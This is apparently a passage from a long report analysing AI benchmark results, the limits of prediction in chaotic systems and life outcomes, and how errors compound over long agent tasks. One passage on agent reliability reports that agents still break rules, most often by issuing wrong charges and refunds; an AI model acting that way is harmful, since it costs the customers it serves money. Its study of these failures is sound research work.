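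Agreement also depends on what the experts have to judge. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six people check 18 AI-written solutions to physics problems. On average, two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful measure. The researchers dropped a question about whether the solutions were coherent because 92% of the ratings were identical, so it barely distinguished one solution from another.

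### Mistakes in the answer key

Questions with a single correct answer avoid most of these disagreements, but the official answer can be wrong. The physics problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of its text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. A physicist who got all 99 right would therefore score about 84%. The error rate may be different in the rest of the exam. The official answer to another question, about metal fatigue, was based on a maximum of ten million stress cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice.

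If a system knows the right answer to a share *a* of the questions, and a share *f* of the official answers are wrong, its score will be about

a × (1 − f)

When 16% of the official answers are wrong (f = 16%), a system that answers 10% of the questions correctly loses less than two percentage points, while one that answers them all correctly loses 16. Faulty answers therefore distort scores most near the top, where people want to know whether a system is perfect. A score above 1 − f is suspicious because the system must have given some of the wrong official answers. Those answers may have been in its training data, or it may have made the same mistakes as the question writers.

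FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all of these faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

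Single faults had already changed the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed a grading error on one problem, worth about two percentage points, and credited five versions of OpenAI's models with solving it. The June corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to the news aggregator backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this, because faulty answers reduce every score by roughly the same proportion.

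### Two near-perfect scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that it had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch scores models on the 41 problems it hasn't published, so 98% means one wrong answer. The result is impressive, but a system that solves only 90% of such problems would get at least 40 of the 41 right about 7% of the time.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. This access can't explain most of Astra's score. Epoch later removed seven problems. Even if all seven were among those it held back, 13 would remain, and Astra, which got only one problem wrong in total, must have solved at least 12 of them.

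FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, which a model submits as a short piece of code, so faulty reasoning can go undetected. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 AI solutions that reached the correct answer contained an error in the reasoning. Those solutions came from models older than Astra, but they show why a mathematician who needs a proof can't rely on the answer alone.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to an open-ended task because nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In each of its small turn-based games, the player has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness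 also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard one. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed conversations, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

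The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. But someone using Astra can choose whatever software works best with it, so the 99.9% score is a better guide to what it can do in practice. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This doesn't establish that it is superhuman, because ARC Prize tested members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

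In another test, where Astra could write and run its own code, it built programs that modelled each game's rules and, in one maze game, checked their predictions against what happened. In effect, it made its own simulator from experience, as King had hoped AI systems could. This was unusually easy to do because, in these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and goals, and don't represent how open-ended the real world is. Astra's result still counts against the claim by Togelius and colleagues that AI systems do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, although these games are much simpler than most commercial video games.

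### Results on professional work

Astra does much worse at the kind of work people do for a living. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, takes its tasks from completed projects contributed by more than 250 industry experts. One task is to add a running cheetah from one video to a video of a race. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and in most cases a program compares its output with a hidden reference.

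In the original *Agents' Last Exam* results from June 2026, the best combination of model and harness fully completed 24% of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands. In Snorkel AI's newer *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9% of 122 tasks completed, while Astra completed 42.6%. The two versions use different sets of tasks, so the rise from 24% to 45.9% may not all be due to better models. But progress is also visible within the new version, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3%.

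Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results someone can check against a clear standard. They give "design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, and suggest instead asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the copy with the original. The test therefore leaves out much of the difficulty of deciding what to make. Even so, about three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than from carrying out a sound plan badly.

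*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) leaves more for the agent to work out. Its 130 healthcare and finance tasks each give the agent a short request, like one a colleague might send, and a folder of files, many of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent must decide whether anything should stop an investment fund's reports from going to a client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 looks like $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems but missed this one.

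An attempt passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, typically about 50 items. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. If meeting 90% of the items were enough, it would pass 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

Strict marking explains only part of these low scores. Suppose an agent has a 97.2% chance of meeting each of 50 checklist items, and its failures are independent. It would meet all of them about 24% of the time, much like Opus 5.5, but it would meet at least 90% of them more than 99% of the time. Opus 5.5 met fewer than 90% of the items in about two attempts out of five, so its mistakes must cluster in some attempts, possibly because a single wrong assumption can make everything that follows wrong. Finley and colleagues describe several models making consistent calculations from a wrong starting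 figure.

A lower pass mark would cause a different problem because the checklist weights every item equally. An agent could get 95% of the items right and still give the wrong advice about whether to send the reports.

The DAYJOB scores have other limitations. Agents couldn't search the web or ask questions, as an employee could. Finley and colleagues give no scores for human professionals, who might also miss one item in 50. Surge AI, the company behind the test, sells data to AI developers. A Claude model did the marking, and another Claude model came first.

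| Test | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The exact answer | 98% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Completing games in few actions | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Completing games in few actions | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Full marks against a hidden reference | 42.6% | Snorkel AI |
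| DAYJOB, finance | Every item on an expert's checklist | 21.5% | Finley and colleagues |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | Every item on an expert's checklist | 11.6% | Finley and colleagues |

The tests also differ in length and in how strictly they are graded, so open-endedness may not explain the whole drop. But Astra's near-perfect scores don't carry over to tasks where it has to work out what matters.

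### An attempt at open-ended research

As with the shop, nobody can list all of a research project's possible experiments or simulate their results, each experiment takes time and money, and there is no agreed score for the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could manage such a project from start to finish. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to specialised processors for experiments. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

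The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though the graders found a few of the minor results interesting. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' decisions about what to study were much worse. They began with ambitious ideas similar to those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both wrote papers over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

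The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback in place of a score. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good this reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

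Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Random variation in peer review is a less likely explanation, because neither paper was close to acceptance and both graders were confident in their scores. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, produced similar failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

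## Limits on predicting the world

Better models may choose better experiments, but even a system that reasoned perfectly would sometimes plan for events that don't happen. If each day has a 70% chance of staying dry, a forecaster who always predicts dry weather will be wrong on about 30% of days, and no other rule does better on average. This is irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor would make with the information it can get.

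Forecasters often state a probability instead of naming an outcome, and the Brier score is a common way to grade them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 on each dry day and 0.49 on each wet one, which averages 0.21. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

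q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is irreducible, and the second is the forecaster's own error. When the true chance is 70%, forecasting 80% worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22, and forecasting 100% worsens it to 0.30.

Detecting the gap between 0.21 and 0.22 would take about 340 independent days of this kind, the number needed for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A short record therefore can't show whether a forecaster of world events, human or AI, is perfect or just good.

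Irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Suppose a barometer divides days with a 70% chance of staying dry into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance. The best expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, but a forecaster who has to name the likelier outcome is still wrong 30% of the time. The barometer is useful even so, because a shopkeeper can put sun hats outside only on the days with a 90% chance of staying dry.

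### Why a pinball is hard to predict

Randomness, lack of computing power and chaos can all prevent accurate prediction, but they have different remedies. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing about a radioactive atom determines exactly when it will decay, so neither better instruments nor faster computers would help. In chess, the position on the board determines the result under perfect play, and the only obstacle to predicting it is the size of the calculation. A chaotic system also follows definite rules, and the calculation may even be easy, but small errors in measuring the system's starting state grow exponentially.

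Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A pinball rolls without friction among three disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and at a distance L = 5 cm from the others. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing between them for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls heading for a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. The angle between their new paths is at least 2d/R (in radians), so when they reach the next disk the distance between them is at least

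L × 2d/R = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the balls start an atom's width apart (10^-10 m), they will be 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it.

More thinking won't help, because the geometry is already simple. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds only about 1.4 bounces to the prediction. Someone who knows the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces, and would need 10,000 times the precision to predict 12.

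Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, partly because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle matters at the scale of atoms. This limit is too low. Under the principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, but the effect is tiny for something as heavy as a steel ball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the starting error could be as small as about 10^-17 m, small enough to predict about 22 bounces. In practice, heat, air and imperfections in the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. The correction supports Heninger's main point, because making the starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

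Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its exact path. For example, someone who can't predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces may still know the average time balls stay among the disks. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

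### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The 1966 study used an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

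Lorenz supplied a reason to think that better measurement couldn't extend the limit indefinitely. In the idealised pinball game, every tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of bounces. In the model Lorenz published in 1969, small-scale errors spread to larger scales, and they do so faster the smaller they are. Suppose errors in large weather systems take five days to ruin a forecast, errors one size smaller take three days to grow into those, and each further step down takes 60% as long as the one before. However small the original error, the forecast can't last longer than

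5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 12.5 days

Many meteorologists use the name "butterfly effect" only for this fixed limit, not for ordinary sensitivity to small errors. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe the physical process in three stages. Tiny errors first grow in storms, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours they completely change the pattern of clouds. They then spread outwards as waves in the air. Finally, they grow into errors in large weather systems, until after about two weeks even the planet-wide pattern is unpredictable.

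Today's forecasts start with errors large enough to skip the first two stages. Selz and Craig (2023) say in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the butterfly effect would become the main problem only if starting errors fell to 10–20% of their current size. Forecasts can therefore still improve before they reach the limit. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days.

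AI models now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, so researchers have asked whether they can also show how far ahead weather can be predicted. In 2023 Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather, a model trained on 39 years of weather records. They ran several forecasts from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, the differences grew explosively in the first few hours. In Pangu they grew slowly and steadily, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too low. Pangu's results would therefore wrongly suggest that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

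The newer study by Selz and Craig tested six AI models with different designs, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some cases disappeared when the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor. All the forecasts started from a single date in June 2021, although they covered the whole globe. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

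Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that both this failure and the models' accuracy arise because the training data leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems without simulating the processes themselves, so it avoids the rapid errors they produce.

Their evidence includes a comparison of Pangu's four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version's were skilful for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew in a way closer to the butterfly effect. This comparison isn't decisive, because the 1-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up.

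A simpler experiment helps distinguish the two explanations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained without the fast variables generally still showed slow error growth, even at the shortest time step. A network trained on all the variables at that time step reproduced the fast error growth, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of a less realistic network trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

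### A claim that the limit is longer

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be more predictable than the two-week figure implies. They ran GraphCast, another AI weather model, from a standard estimate of the weather at a given moment. They then compared the forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting estimate to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the squared error at day ten by an average of 86%. In 61 longer runs, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

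Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. They claim only that some starting conditions give accurate forecasts beyond two weeks, which should be impossible if small errors always ruin a forecast by then. But adjusting millions of numbers until a model matches a known outcome may also hide the model's own mistakes. When they gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu, another weather model, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, while GraphCast's fell by 62% on the same day.

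A later test by the same researchers weakens their earlier interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, reported in November 2026, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting weather unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting weather in the same 36 cases. A good fit to the known outcome therefore doesn't show whether the measurements or the model caused the error.

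They then kept a change to the starting weather only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. With this restriction, the changes reduced GraphCast's error in pressure patterns by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu's by 21% instead of 14%. Some of the original correction was probably real, but much of it seems to have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they can't separate genuine correction from overfitting.

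The two-week limit comes from theory and simulations, so it could be wrong by some days. But these experiments don't show that anyone can beat it with a forecast made in advance.

Forecasters can look further ahead if they predict less detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. They report that it performs about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A forecast that the fifth week will probably be unusually dry may be enough for a farmer, but not for a couple who want to know whether it will rain on their wedding day.

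### Predicting people's lives

No known equations describe how people's lives unfold, so researchers have to estimate from data how predictable lives are. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They used surveys of 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

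The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and tested the predictions on others. They measured accuracy with R², the proportional reduction in squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

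These scores don't measure irreducible error directly, since a larger survey or a better method might have done better. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) examined the causes in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, using interviews with 40 of the families and a standard way to divide up the error:

expected squared error = variation among people with the same data + error in learning from limited data

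Data from more families would reduce the learning error. The variation among people with the same data is harder to remove. Some of it comes from facts the survey didn't ask about or recorded too crudely, so better questions would help. But some comes from events after the last survey. If a parent dies when a child is 12, the answers given at age nine may have contained no sign of it.

Chaos in the brain may also make people harder to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that where brain activity is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. But much of what people do doesn't depend on the exact timing of each neuron, so it is easy to predict that a commuter will go to work on Monday. The Fragile Families predictions were poor, but the results don't show that chaos was the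 reason.

### Acting without a forecast

A system that can't predict something may still achieve its goal. Heninger notes that professional pinball players do well by avoiding the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. He calculated a limit on how long anyone can predict a ball's path among three disks, but that limit doesn't cap a player's score.

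To prove that a goal has a low ceiling, someone would have to show that every way of reaching it depends on something unpredictable, which is much harder than finding one unpredictable quantity. The general argument from chaos also applies to people, who can't predict the weather a month ahead but still farm and run airlines. It therefore gives no reason to think that people are already close to the best possible performance.

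A weaker version of the argument is that intelligence matters less when the future is hard to predict. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman support this with Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion because chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and because a smaller advantage from intelligence could still matter.

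How well a system can do despite unpredictable events depends on how it handles them. It can choose a plan that works whatever happens. Suppose a shop's only display shelf earns $100 a day if it holds sun hats on a dry day or umbrellas on a rainy one, and nothing if the stock is wrong. With a 70% chance of dry weather, always displaying hats earns $70 a day on average. Splitting the shelf equally earns $50 every day. The split removes the risk of a day with no sales, but it isn't near-perfect, because a perfect forecaster would earn $100 a day.

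Other plans get almost perfect results because many unpredictable events average out. A casino with a single-zero roulette wheel loses about 49% of the bets on red or black. Over a million independent $1 bets, it can expect to win about $27,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,000. An overall loss is so unlikely that the casino can ignore it, even though it can't predict a single spin. This works only when the bets are small and mostly independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses on the same coast can't rely on averages as much, because one hurricane could damage most of them.

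A system can also change its surroundings so that there is less to predict. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, and the motor needs no information about which way the pendulum is leaning. Similarly, a heated greenhouse can keep tomatoes at a safe temperature without a weather forecast. The result can be near-perfect if the system controls everything that matters and the power stays on. Controlling the conditions across a whole region is much harder. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather by seeding clouds, but controlling it would require new adjustments every day as errors grew.

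Frequent correction can help even more. Suppose a machine could return the pinball to within 0.1 mm of its planned path after every bounce. The error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before each correction, so the ball could stay near its path for any number of bounces. If the machine could act only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach more than 6 cm and the machine would lose control of the ball. Success depends on correcting errors faster than they grow, so a simple controller that acts quickly may do better than an intelligent one that acts slowly.

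The shop can use this method too. If an employee can swap the hats for umbrellas when the first clouds appear, the shop will earn nearly $100 a day without any forecast. If the supplier needs orders three months ahead, the shop can't fix an umbrella shortage when clouds appear, so it must rely on the odds again. Competitors, unlike the weather, can also respond to each correction.

Correcting errors along the way gives near-perfect results only when the system can see an error early and has the means to reverse it in time. A social worker who visits a family every month doesn't need to predict an eviction six years ahead. She can notice unpaid rent and help the family apply for support. This would probably prevent some evictions, but others would follow a sudden job loss between visits or cost more to prevent than she could offer. And if the task is the forecast itself, such as telling a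 bank today which borrowers will still be paying in six years, later corrections can't improve the answer.

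## How errors recur and add up over long tasks

AI models can make mistakes even when a task involves nothing unpredictable. A photo of a neon sign shows what colour its letters are, and a strong model can usually identify it. But if someone asks the same question several times, or changes it slightly, the model may get one of the answers wrong.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google DeepMind released a test of this weakness, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. Other families test simple sums, everyday physics or following a formatting rule.

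The four questions in a family follow the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 out of 16, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 92.4% of the families. When one success in four attempts was enough, it scored 100%, so most of its failures came from inconsistency rather than from questions it could never answer. The gap between the one-in-four score and the share of families passed was much larger for weaker models. The last-placed model scored nearly 99% on the first measure but passed 18.6% of the families.

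If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did better than this because its mistakes cluster. For example, a model that made no mistakes in 92% of the families and got 27.5% of the answers wrong in the rest would have about the same two scores as Astra. Someone who knew which families contained the mistakes could rely completely on that model's answers in all the others.

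Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. The models could not run code or search the web, so the results may understate what an agent with image-processing tools could do.

Astra's 92.4% comes from an exam that concentrates on questions models find awkward, so it isn't a success rate for everyday questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the researchers had dropped every starting question that fewer than three of four raters answered correctly. If the raters' mistakes were independent, they would get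 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time, though their mistakes probably cluster too.

Four days after launch, the exam's live leaderboard still showed the models in the same order, with Astra first. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on these questions over the previous six months and asks the public to submit new ones that models still get wrong.

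### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

The exam tests single answers, but an agent has to carry out a whole task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind Princeton's public comparison of agents, divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
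- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds if a tool fails, the data arrive in a different format or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules, and how much harm this causes.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each model also attempted 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier work had found mistakes in them. They ran every task five times, wrote five rewordings of each request, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

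Accuracy rose steadily over this period, but reliability lagged, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. But they acknowledge that the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty and in how well the testing procedure suits them, so two sets aren't enough to establish the cause.

Agents handled broken tools well but were surprisingly sensitive to how a request was worded, so "cancel my subscription" might work when "end my plan" didn't. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do the same task. In repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar actions but take them in a different order.

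The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets the same consistency score, 1, as an agent that always succeeds. If a new model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task that the old model could never do, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the new model is more useful and its chance of four successes in a row rises from zero to 41%. The researchers deliberately chose measures that don't depend on accuracy, so slow progress in their reliability score doesn't show that agents fail as often as they used to. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a consistency of 0.96, and further gains in accuracy raise both its consistency and its chance of repeated success.

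The results on predictability may matter more to someone deciding whether to use an agent. Recent models are better calibrated, so tasks given 80% confidence succeed closer to 80% of the time. But if an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and gives every task 80% confidence, its scores are well calibrated but don't help the user decide which results to check. On the airline tasks, confidence scores generally got better at separating likely successes from likely failures. On GAIA they didn't improve noticeably, and for some of the newest models they got worse.

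Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind of violation. Another AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

### When every step has to succeed

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. The formula for pass^k also applies to an agent that must get n independent steps right, each with probability p:

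success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time is more likely to fail than succeed once a task reaches 23 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes only 37% of 100-step tasks.

By the same formula, an agent that completes 99% of 1,000-step tasks needs p^1000 = 0.99. The reliability of each step, p, must then be about 0.99999, or one error in 100,000 steps.

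| Errors per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Small improvements in per-step reliability can let an agent finish much longer tasks. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate.

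Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that this formula shows a basic flaw in language models, which write one token at a time. If each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

This argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. If they cluster, as Astra's do on the exam, long answers do better than the formula predicts.

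LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Long answers are now common enough to test the argument. If a model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a mathematics problem, it can make only about one fatal error per five million tokens to be right 98% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was on FrontierMath Tier 4. Models probably make many more errors than that and correct most of them. The formula still holds if *e* counts only the errors that a model never corrects. But then counting a model's mistakes doesn't give *e*, which could be extremely small.

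In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the formula on nine models with tasks of up to 32 steps, such as keeping track of several account balances. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, p^n fitted the decline in success better than two alternative curves did. But some results were much worse than the formula predicts. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded in 87% of its attempts at chains of eight links. If each link carried the same risk, it would have succeeded in about 76% of its attempts at 16 links, but it succeeded in 13%.

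Mittal also gave the models a shorter record of their earlier steps, in case long inputs were causing the failures. Success then fell faster as tasks grew longer, probably because the models lost track of what they had already done.

In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes as a sign that the risk of error rises during a task. But an early wrong balance can make later balances wrong even if the agent makes no new mistakes, so the drop doesn't show that a run with no errors so far becomes more likely to go wrong. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old by late 2026 standards. Mittal's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are unreliable. With the average success rate of 61% per step that they use, the formula gives 2% over eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

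### Half-lives and time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in four out of five. These lengths are in human working time, so the agent may finish much faster.

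To find these horizons, METR runs agents on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

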